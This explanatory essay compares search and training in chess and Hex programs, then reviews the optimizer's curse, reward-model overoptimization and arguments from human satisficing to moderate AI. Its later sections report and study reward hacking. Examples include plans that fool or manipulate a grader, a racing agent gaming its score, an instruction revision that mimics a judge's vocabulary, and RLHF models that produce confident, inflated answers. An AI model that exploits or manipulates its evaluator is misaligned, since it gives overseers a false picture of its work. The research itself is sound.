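Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. For each legal move, π is the share of search visits it received and p is the probability the policy gave it. The formula leaves out a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

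Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 60%, B 30% and C 10%. The search finds a problem with A and gives 15% of its visits to A, 80% to B and 5% to C. The program plays B. The second part of the error is 1.15 for this position, and it would fall to 0.61, its lowest possible value, if the policy's probabilities matched the search's visit shares. Training moves the probabilities toward those shares. When a similar position comes up, the policy is more likely to propose B immediately, and the search can spend its time on the moves that follow B.

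### Exchanging search for training

If training teaches a network what a search would find, a program with more training should need less search to play equally well. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones chose Hex because the board is easy to resize and a fast version of the game is easy to write. An existing program also plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which allowed him to measure how far each network fell short of perfect play. Nobody can do this for full games of chess.

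Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, saved copies at many stages of training, and had the copies play one another. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute raised a program's rating by about 500 Elo points.

On the largest board, Jones also varied how many positions the programs searched before each move, from one to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same level of play by a factor of about 15. If a program needs to search 225 positions per move to reach some level of play, one with ten times the training compute would need about 15, and one with a hundred times would need only one, which means it would play directly from the network's output.

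This surprised Jones, who had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computation than gaining it through training. A search has to improve the choice in only one position, while training has to improve choices in every position that might come up. But a program needs to be trained only once, and the training reduces the search it needs at every move.

Jones also found that a program with twice as much training compute as its opponent won about two thirds of their games, which resembles the earlier comparison between thinking of better options and thinking of more. In a simple contest where the highest random number wins, a player who draws twice as many numbers as the other also wins two thirds of the time. Jones speculated that training may give a program a larger pool of strategies to choose from, though he said the match could be a coincidence. The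 exchange rate of ten to fifteen comes from one game on a small board, and may differ for chess.

### Chess with almost no search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to build a chess program that plays without look-ahead search, described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict these estimates. During play, the program uses the network to evaluate every legal move, without examining the opponent's possible replies, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

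This program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs it reached only 2299, which is also its rating in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held between engines. They suggest three reasons for the gap of nearly 600 points:

- People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, but programs play on. The network sometimes wandered in winning positions, because many moves looked equally certain to win.
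- People on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be on the same scale.
- The network made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

To reduce the wandering, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the program's top five moves when all of them appeared to be winning. The program therefore had some help from search in positions it had almost won.

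In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use this gap to argue for calling such programs "master" rather than "grandmaster" level. The ratings used to support the "grandmaster" label come from fast online games or from matches between engines. Online ratings tend to be much higher than ordinary tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games against people.

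Miłosz and colleagues started with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method. The network processes each position in a single pass, and the program plays the move with the highest probability. They saw two problems with training such a network to imitate a search. First, the share of visits a move receives in a search is only a rough guide to which move is best for a player who cannot search. Second, the training games come from a stronger player, so they contain different positions from those the network reaches on its own.

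They therefore had the network play against itself without search and learn from the results. Their best version gained about 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of eight. The true gain may be smaller, because they picked this version from many and luck probably helped it come first. Its puzzle results show that the improvement came from moving some correct moves from second place to first. The original network had usually ranked the right move second in positions it got wrong. The extra training fixed none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%.

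Miłosz and colleagues also trained the same network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on new puzzles, a proxy for playing strength, rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, by far the largest gain in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points. It scored only 22% in 1,000 games against the original network. The researchers attribute the fall to the difference between puzzles and the positions that arise in the program's own games. Unlike most ordinary positions, a puzzle has a single clearly winning move.

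### Look-ahead inside a network

A program that runs no search procedure may still look ahead in some way. Earlier researchers found that one of Leela's networks represents future moves internally and uses them to choose the next one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied what happens to this information as it passes through the network's 15 layers in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. After each layer, they worked out which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

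Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which the winning move ranked first in a middle layer of the network but not in the final one. In almost half of them, the solution led to checkmate. The network was still looking ahead, since future moves in the winning line continued to affect the probability of the right move. In one position, cutting a single connection that carried this information lowered that probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

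Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers contained a general preference for safe play. They tested this by altering the network's internal activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 positions. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. Given the results of the experiment that trained on puzzles alone, this change may not also make the network better at whole games.

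The training objective did not favor safe moves in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average. The preference for safety was probably a good rule for ordinary games that the network also applied to unusual positions. Similarly, a familiar checkmate kept human masters from finding a shorter one. With enough search during play, Leela found the winning moves that its network had missed.

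### Search on a human scale

People search more than a program making a single pass, but less than AlphaZero, which searches millions of positions. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a model on written records of games and engині evaluations. The model can keep track of the board, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. They combined it with Monte Carlo tree search and varied the number of simulations.

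| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

Schultz and colleagues say the model searches roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, which they consider comparable to a human player. The grandmaster Campitelli studied averaged 370 positions, which is within this range. But a simulation is not quite the same as a position a person considers, because the model can evaluate many legal moves in each simulation.

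The ratings are also uncertain. Schultz and colleagues estimated them from games against Stockfish at various strengths. They used Stockfish's ratings in fast games, which their own program would be too slow to play. The differences between rows are more reliable than the ratings. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations, each doubling added about 50 points.

A much smaller program also plays well with little search. Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, trained a network to place chess positions in an abstract space, with winning positions for White towards one side and those for Black towards the other. The program follows the three moves that lead furthest in the right direction, then does the same for each reply. At a depth of five moves it follows at most 364 positions, and its estimated rating is above 2500. However, the network has to score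 every legal move to find the best three, so with 35 legal moves per position it would score about 4,200 positions.

### What more search still adds

All these programs play well with little search, but most would play better with more. Ruoss and colleagues included AlphaZero and Leela in their engine tournament, each with its search switched on and off:

| Program | Policy alone | Value of each possible next position | With 400 simulations |
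|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Four hundred simulations are few for an engine, but they raised Leela's rating by 566 points over its policy alone. A player with that advantage would expect to score about 96%. In Hex, Jones found that the same network played substantially better with a larger search, until its results levelled off. Silver and colleagues found that extra thinking time helped AlphaZero more than Stockfish, so a program that searches selectively can still gain a great deal from searching longer.

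Language models, which can write out their reasoning before answering, provide further evidence that search helps. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues had 27 models play one another at four-in-a-row, the game van Opheusden and colleagues used to study human planning. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, Chen and Li's team used another language model to list every move and reply considered in that reasoning.

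Models that searched more won more games. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran one model at two levels of effort. It searched more and won more often at the higher level, with the same network and training, which suggests that the pattern arises not only because better models happen to write more. The extra effort may also have improved its reasoning in other ways, such as by giving it more chances to correct mistakes about the board.

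The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate. After controlling for that number, how far ahead the model looked made no detectable difference. The models' deepest lines averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, compared with estimates of 4 to 6 for people. The models also made little use of the later moves they considered. Chen and colleagues predicted each model's choice from its written search in two ways, one using all the later moves it had considered and the other using only the position right after each candidate move. When the predictions differed, the method that left out later moves was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

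Hamara and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their chess program. Looking further ahead brought the largest gains, and considering five candidate moves instead of three added little, probably because their network already puts the best moves among its top three. A language model new to four-in-a-row may leave the best move out of a short list, so it gains more from a longer one, like the novice in the earlier model. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with only 14 models they could have missed a modest benefit from depth.

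### Search moved into training

Every strong chess program described here reached its level with a great deal of search at some stage. Those that play with almost no search still largely depend on searches their makers ran in advance. AlphaZero and Leela learn their policies from the results of searches. Stockfish would need about 24 years, one evaluation at a time, to produce the estimates that Ruoss and colleagues used. Even the network that Miłosz and colleagues improved without search had first learned from a program that searched.

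But the earlier search was not exhaustive either. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of its 15.3 billion estimates. Even at 100 million positions per second, it would have examined fewer than 10^17 positions in total. Simon puts the number of legal ways to play sixteen moves of chess at 10^24, which is at least ten million times as many.

The networks also do more than look up stored answers. Schultz and colleagues found that almost none of the positions their model met between moves 20 and 50 had appeared in its training data, so training must have taught it something general about which moves are good. Training gives these programs the better ideas that were assumed for the expert in the earlier model of an expert and a novice, and researchers can measure how much computing that training takes.

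The objection is a good answer to the claim that strong play requires little search in total, but it does not support the idea that choosing well requires examining many options at the moment of choice. In Jones's experiments, a network with enough training could match a weaker one that searched hundreds of positions per move.

The same distinction applies to people. Chess players analyse their games, solve problems, and study positions that others have already examined in depth. For this reason, Chassy and Gobet called memorized opening moves compiled search. When a master in a simultaneous exhibition spends a few seconds on a move, counting the positions considered leaves out this earlier work, just as counting only one pass through a network leaves out its training.

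Practice also deepens people's search, as well as replacing some of it. Van Opheusden and colleagues' players looked further ahead as they gained experience, much as a better policy helps AlphaZero use its search well. Nobody has measured an exchange rate like Jones's for people, and doing so would be difficult. People learn from far fewer games than these programs, and they learn partly from explanations. A researcher would have to record how much players search during years of study as well as at the board. Think-aloud studies cover only a few decisions, each lasting half an hour at most.

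## Flawed objectives: when examining fewer options reduces the damage

Chess and Hex programs aim to win, which is what their developers want, and more search usually improves their results. In most other tasks, developers have to use a proxy, and a proxy will give some options higher scores than they deserve. A search that covers more options is more likely to find one of these. This is the best reason to think a selective searcher is safer than an exhaustive one, even if both take the highest-scoring option they find.

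### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the true values of a set of options follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chooser sees only scores, and each score is the true value plus an error. The errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values. The score of an option picked at random is right on average. The highest score is too high on average, an effect called the optimizer's curse, because the option that comes first is usually both good and overrated.

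Because of the errors, the scores are more spread out than the true values and have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of three scores therefore averages 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.20. Since true values and errors vary equally, each contributes half of this, so the winner's true value and error both average 0.60. With 100 options, the best score averages 3.55, and the winner's true value and error both average 1.77.

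Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors: true value and error contribute to the gain in proportion to their variances. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, error would make up four fifths of the winning score, and the highest-scoring of 100 options would have a true value of 1.12 and an error of 4.49.

In these examples, someone who examines 100 options is more disappointed than someone who examines three, but still gets a better option. The usual remedy is to discount high scores. In the first example, the chooser should halve every score, which corrects the expectations but leaves the same option in first place. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores are less reliable than others and the chooser knows which.

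Better candidates help more. If the expert from the earlier model, whose ideas average 2, judged three ideas with errors of this size, the winner would have a true value of 2.60 and an error of only 0.60.

### When more options make the result worse

Examining more options can lower the true value of the highest-scoring option if huge errors are more common than huge true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When a scorer makes such errors, an extreme score is most likely the result of one enormous error.

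Kwa and colleagues considered a chooser who accepts any option that scores above a threshold. They proved that raising the threshold eventually makes the accepted options no better than average if the errors in the scores are independent of the options' true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail.

A rare glitch can have a similar effect. Suppose a scorer scores every option correctly, except that it gives one in 1,000 a score of 100 regardless of its true value. The table compares the results with those for normally distributed errors.

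| Options examined | True value of the winner, normal errors | True value of the winner, rare glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Someone with the glitchy scorer should stop after examining a little over 100 options. If they examine 10,000, they will almost certainly find a glitch and do no better than if they had chosen at random.

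Even normally distributed errors can produce this reversal if the scorer is less consistent about bad options than good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-n sampling on questions with definite right answers. In this method, a language model writes n answers and a scorer picks the one it rates highest.

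Suppose half of the answers are right. Right answers score 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Among 100 answers, the best right answer scores about 3.7 and the best wrong one about 3.4. Among 10,000, they score about 5.2 and 5.5, so the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong. Yano and colleagues showed that under these conditions, the accuracy of picking the highest-scoring answer falls towards zero as the number of answers grows, even though right answers score higher on average.

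Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people will prefer. The scores mostly appeared to have light tails, though one test was ambiguous. If errors have light tails and are independent of true value, optimizing the score further can keep improving the result. But Kwa and colleagues thought that errors in practice probably depend on true value, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

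### Searching every plan

Some AI safety researchers have made a broader argument from the optimizer's curse. If an AI system proposes plans for making diamonds, and a grader scores each plan by how many diamonds it is predicted to produce, some plans will get an enormous score without producing many diamonds. One might exploit a mistake in the grader's model of the world. If the grader relies on human judgement, another might include a message that manipulates the judge. A system that searches all possible plans for the highest score will consider these plans and prefer them to any plan that doesn't exploit the grader.

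A broader search is more likely to find a plan that fools the grader. If a plan has 20 steps and there are ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^20 plans. If one in 10^15 of them fools the grader, that makes 100,000 such plans, and an exhaustive search finds them all. Someone who thinks of five ordinary plans has about a 1 in 200 trillion chance of including one.

People also misjudge the few plans they consider. A scientist in a bad mood may underrate one of three possible projects and choose a worse one. But this kind of error is usually small, because the scientist was not looking for the project that would produce the largest error.

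Another part of the argument is the distinction between using an evaluation and aiming for a high one. A pupil who wants to learn may ask what a teacher would think of an essay plan, but one who wants only the teacher's approval benefits from anything that fools the teacher, and will get better at finding such things with age. According to the argument, developers should try to build systems like the first pupil and stop trying to build a grader that no plan can fool.

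Critics reply that limited search can also turn up dangerous ideas. People consider few plans but still fall for scams, join cults and invent destructive ideologies, sometimes while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might come up with at least as many bad ideas. No system could examine all 10^20 plans, so in practice the comparison is between limited searches of different strengths.

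Another reply is that a system can have a flawed goal without a separate grader. Suppose a system cares directly about making diamonds and finds that it could make them faster by allowing some impurities. It has to decide whether the results would still count as diamonds. If its concept of a diamond differs slightly from its makers', its search for faster methods may lead it to exploit the difference. Defenders of the argument answer that such a system would try to protect its concept from errors, since it wants diamonds rather than high scores. But the concept it protects may not be the one its makers intended.

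Critics also point out that planning is useful, so developers will probably build systems that plan. Defenders agree that systems should plan but think searching every plan is wasteful, because the system must constantly prevent its own search from exploiting flaws in its grader.

In the same debate, one researcher suggested asking a language model for a long essay in praise of a company. If the model wrote it in the normal way, the essay would probably be sensible. But a search for the text of that length to which the model assigns the highest probability might return the word "good" hundreds of times. The example is a prediction, but it shows why some designs, such as quantilizers, keep to familiar kinds of output. Quantilizers choose at random from the better options in a set of ordinary actions.

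### Fresh answers and learned answers

A related argument concerns when a system optimizes. Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls it direct optimization when a system computes the best answer afresh for each new situation, as a chess program does when it searches from the current position. In amortized optimization, a system learns a mapping from situations to answers from many examples and then applies it, as a chess network does when it chooses a move in a single pass. The name comes from accounting, because the large amount of computation used in training is spread over many decisions that each need little.

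Millidge gives several reasons to think amortized systems are safer:

- With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find an answer unlike anything it has done before. An amortized system can go only as far from its training examples as its network can generalize.
- More computing power lets an amortized system model its examples more accurately. If dangerous behaviour is rare in the examples, better modelling should keep it rare.
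- Developers can shape an amortized system through its training data as well as through its reward.
- An amortized system needs a lot of data to gain new abilities, so sudden jumps are less likely.

Millidge also argues that a direct optimizer looks for actions that will earn reward, while an amortized system repeats and extends behaviour that earned reward during training. The amortized system therefore need not look for ways to raise its reward in a new situation.

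Millidge expects advanced AI to combine the two, as people seem to do. People mostly act from habit when a task is familiar, but can plan when it is new and matters to them. The essay also acknowledges that training could produce a network that searches internally. Millidge thought this would be difficult for networks that process each input in a fixed number of steps, but was less sure about models that can pass information from one step to the next by writing it down.

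Some of that caution was justified. Sandmann and colleagues found look-ahead inside a chess network that makes a single pass, and language models playing four-in-a-row compared moves in their written reasoning. These findings make it harder to classify a system as amortized just because it is a neural network, though they don't show that such systems search as widely as a conventional chess engine.

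Readers of the essay raised other objections. One argued that almost any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution, so fitting that description does not make a system harmless. Another pointed out that developers can use extra computing power to generate more training data. A system that explores widely during training may find the same harmful solutions as a direct optimizer and learn to repeat them. Removing those solutions from the data might be as hard as stopping a direct optimizer from finding them.

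### Selecting outputs or training the model

Another reader pointed out that language models can be used to compare the two kinds of optimization. A developer can use a reward model for best-of-n sampling, which compares responses each time someone asks a question. The developer can also use the same reward model for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that high-scoring responses become more likely. After that, the model can write one response without comparing it to others.

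Researchers often measure how far each method moves a model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the changed model gives, they divide its new probability by its old one and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, in units called nats. Best-of-n sampling moves a model by at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

nats, which is 0.43 for three responses, 3.6 for 100 and about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning can move a model just as far without drawing many samples for each question. Suppose training makes a model always give a response that it previously gave once in 22,000 attempts. The model has also moved 10 nats, and it needs only one sample to give that response.

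Gao and colleagues compared the two methods under a flawed score. Because human judgements are expensive, they instead used a reward model with six billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to supply the "gold" score, which stood for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, to imitate its judgements, and used each one's score as a proxy.

Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as optimization against the proxy continued. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n sampling followed

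R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold score well. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different formula fitted better:

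R = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve or damage the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard the two methods optimize, because a model can change a lot in ways that do not affect the score. The results looked much more alike when they compared the methods at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n sampling. A model that had learned from the proxy could therefore exploit the proxy's errors without comparing responses at decision time.

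With normal errors alone, the gold score would keep rising along with the proxy. Its fall suggests that the proxies had other kinds of error, such as overrating responses unlike those in their training data.

Similar problems occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied language models trained directly on people's comparisons. It found that the formula for reinforcement learning also described how these models' quality, as judged by GPT-4, changed as they moved away from their original behaviour.

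A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. Suppose a faulty scorer gives a million points to one in a million of a model's responses. If training raises the frequency of those responses to one in 1,000, the average score rises by about 1,000 points, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores have heavy tails, policies with very high scores and almost no divergence always exist. They did not show that training would usually produce them.

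### Recent comparisons

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' approach with larger models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers optimized against the proxies using best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which makes each response more or less likely depending on its score.

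The same law fitted both methods closely. With M comparisons to train the proxy and a limit of K nats on the divergence, the improvement in true score was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Once the divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the proxy provides no more useful information, and optimizing it further risks exploiting its errors. Increasing M from 1,000 to a million only doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much data would support about twice the divergence and an improvement about 40% larger.

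Training can also recover much of what selection achieves. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds how far a single response from a trained model can fall short of the best of several responses from the model that generated its training data. The bound tightens as training reduces the error. It applies to the score used in training, so if that score is flawed, the trained model may learn to exploit its flaws too.

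How many options it takes to cause harm depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an invented system that has five possible outputs, whose true values range from 0 to 0.9. One scorer overrates two poor outputs that the system seldom produces, and another overrates a worthless output that the system produces half the time. The following averages come from Wahi's numbers.

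| Outputs compared | True value, rare outputs overrated | True value, common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

If the proxy overrates only rare outputs, comparing ten outputs is much better than comparing 1,000, but if it overrates the common output, comparing even three is worse than taking the first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise allows for cases where any selection by the proxy lowers true quality, and others where quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then recovers.

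Wahi also calculated what happens when optimization changes the outputs' probabilities directly, as a simple stand-in for training. With the rare outputs overrated, the true value rose to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Real training may not follow this path, but the example shows that the problem can remain even when the resulting system produces one output at a time, with no comparison at decision time.

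In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a simulated robot. A trained network proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted their results and selected one. Over 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposals from one to 75 raised the share of attempts that succeeded safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate simulator would have raised it to 49.8%, so the errors eliminated about half of the possible gain, but the robot still did better than with one proposal.

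On some tasks, however, more proposals led to worse results. When the simulator's object positions were off by about 10 centimetres in each direction, the robot handed over a soda in 50% of attempts with five proposals and 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect clearly, and each figure is based on only ten attempts. In a larger set of decisions, when the robot could choose only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, it chose an unsafe one 95 times with five proposals and 161 times with 75.

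In another test, the researchers kept the number of proposals at 75 but had the robot choose among them at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely, instead of always taking the top one. When the simulator exaggerated how strongly the arm would respond, this raised the safe success rate from 47.8% to 52.2%. The number of options cannot explain the improvement, because it did not change. Choosing almost at random lost most of the benefit, because the scores still contained useful information.

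The quality of the scorer matters as well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which three reward models each chose from up to 405 responses. The standard model scored its choices higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, rated the standard model's choices lowest.

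### Exploiting a score without comparing options

Trained systems can also exploit a flawed score in practice. According to Khattar and colleagues, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies using scores from a network that evaluated images of the robot's work. The training could make the robot handle the wrong object more often, because the network sometimes scored this failure above a real success. Once the robot had learned this behaviour, it could repeat it without comparing many actions.

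Wahi describes another recent case, in which the change was in a system's written instructions. The system finds defects, and its developers used a language model to judge its explanations. An automatic process revised the instructions and used the judge to test the results. One revision made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the share of reported defects that were real did not change. The search took place during the revisions, and the system could then use the shortcut on every new case without searching again.

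Developers see similar patterns when they train language models with human feedback. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes training runs in which the reward keeps rising while the model's results on other tests peak and then decline. Typical signs include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

The problem is older than today's language models. Kwa and colleagues recall a 2016 program that was trained on the score of a racing game and got a high score without finishing the course. In a milder example, the chess network that trained only on puzzles played whole games worse afterwards. Neither program used search at decision time.

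### Counting selection during training

To add training to the first example of the optimizer's curse, suppose a developer repeatedly takes the best of 100 options according to the flawed score, then trains a network to imitate the winners. The winners have an average error of 1.77. If the network imitates them perfectly, it produces one option at a time with the same average error. Someone who counted the options the network considered would find only one and might conclude that the optimizer's curse did not apply.

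Training can even make a flaw easier to reach. If one in a million of a model's responses fools the scorer, best-of-100 sampling has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. A training run that draws ten million responses will find about ten, and can make such responses more likely each time. Gao and colleagues note that each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model produced by the previous step, whereas best-of-n sampling always draws from the original model.

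The damage therefore depends mainly on how much the flawed score has influenced the final output, both through training and through choices at decision time. Nobody has a single good measure of this influence. The number of options examined leaves out training, and the KL divergence gives misleading comparisons between methods. The proxy score a system reaches is better for comparing methods that use the same proxy, but it does not show how much of the score is error.

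The number of options examined at decision time still matters when the flawed score has not already shaped the source of those options. The five ordinary plans in the diamond example are unlikely to fool the grader because nobody selected them for high grades. If the planner had spent years learning which plans get the highest grades, examining only five would offer much less protection.

Millidge's distinction also matters for testing, even after training is counted. If a trained network's weights stay the same and it does no further search, developers' tests before release cover much of what it will do in similar situations. But a system that runs a new search each time it is used can behave in ways its developers didn't test when someone gives it more computing power, even if its training hasn't changed.

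## From human satisficing to AI: which versions of the argument survive

Few people argue from human satisficing to moderate AI in a form as simple as the five steps set out at the beginning. Writers who reason from people or companies to machines mostly rely on other premises, some of which are more plausible.

### How writers use the human case

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity, including one about what it means to pursue a goal. Grace defines utility maximization as always doing what maximizes a particular measure of value, given one's beliefs. No physical system could do the necessary computation, so people and machines are at best "pseudo-agents", which push towards goals without being utility maximizers.

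Real systems can get much better than moderate results without searching exhaustively. No program can search chess to the end, yet programs play far better than people. Grace does not suggest otherwise, and says of humans that "they seem enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming." Her argument is about consistency. A pseudo-agent can tend to bring something about without taking every opportunity to do so. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge list of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep the house very tidy, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so.

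Another argument, that AI systems will not become fanatical maximizers, confuses the two senses of maximizing. It starts from the premise that developers train networks through many small improvements and settle for a local peak because trying every possible setting would take too long. "Global maximizer" then refers both to a process that tries every setting and to a system that would sacrifice anything to its goal. But a training process that stops at a local peak can still produce systems that pursue their objectives very hard, such as the strongest chess networks.

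In the same argument, a shop asks two AI systems for the most appealing storefront colour. One reads up for a few days and suggests light green. The other spends a year on simulations and finds a shade that is 2% more appealing. Most shops would prefer the first system, but its answer is already within 2% of the best. The example shows that customers will not pay for an exhaustive search, but it doesn't show how strongly the system optimizes for the best outcome.

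Some alignment researchers use people as evidence without relying on satisficing. They point out that many people come to care about children, pets and strangers who have little power over them, and propose studying how a brain learns to care. Critics answer that human kindness may depend on people having roughly equal power. The researchers reply that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles of bird flight also apply to aircraft that can.

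In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal." He says that models inherit many humanlike motivations from the human writing they learn from. He also says that models stay coherent for longer as they become more capable, and that some of their strange behaviours could be persistent and destructive.

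*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests a theory that more intelligent entities, humans included, are less well described by a single goal. It divides a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is not:

error = bias² + variance

The paper measures incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, while a strong one has 0.01 and 0.04. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, but total error falls from 0.40 to 0.05. A model can therefore become more incoherent by this measure while its results get closer to the best possible. The measure is useful for predicting what failures will look like, but it does not show that capable systems settle for less than they could achieve.

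*The secret to human 'brilliance' that AI just can't match* (Levitt, 2026) contrasts human satisficing with AI. It describes experiments by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues in which groups of 24 to 96 people tried to agree on a name for a face without talking to each other. Groups of every size took 20 to 30 rounds. A model in which people adopt a convention once they have seen just enough evidence for it explained their choices better than three rival models. Guilbeault thinks people decide this way partly because they lack data and cannot expand their brains as companies expand data centres. If so, this reason for satisficing applies much less to AI systems. Levitt does link wide search to good results, describing language models as supposedly taking in as much information as possible to reach the optimal solution.

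### Many goals at once

One can rebuild the argument without mentioning search by starting from Schmidtz's point that time spent on one goal leaves less for others. Someone who divides 40 free hours a week equally between chess and family will play worse chess than they could. Competing goals therefore limit how well a person can achieve each one.

The limit depends on how much there is to divide. An AI system with the same two goals and ten times as many hours could split its time just as evenly and still spend 200 hours a week on chess. Amodei's critics add that having many goals does little to protect anyone whose interests are not among them. A system whose goals are to make paperclips, staples and a hundred other objects can use every resource it gets for those goals, leaving nothing for anything else.

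A better version requires acceptable results on all the goals together. Suppose a planner needs at least 50 points for income and 70 for air quality, and a plan scores 80 and 60. The plan fails because air quality is 10 points too low, and no amount of extra income can make up for that. People care about hundreds of things, many of them connected, so it would be harder for a system to ruin some of them if it had to do acceptably on a large share of the others.

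This argument doesn't depend on thinking taking a lot of time or effort, so it could apply to AI if training gives a system the same range of concerns that people have. Amodei's point about inherited motivations is some reason to expect that of language models, but less reason to expect it of a system that learns mainly from a score.

### Standards that stay fixed

Unlike a threshold based on the time and effort of searching, a fixed aspiration level limits results even when thinking takes no time or effort. But people's standards often change, as those of house sellers and chess players seem to.

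A fixed standard also has to be achievable. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that scores each action by multiplying its share of past trials by its average reward minus the standard. Suppose action A has made up 80% of trials with an average reward of 0.7, while B has made up 20% with an average of 0.9. With a standard of 0.6, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the learner stays with A even though B has the higher average reward.

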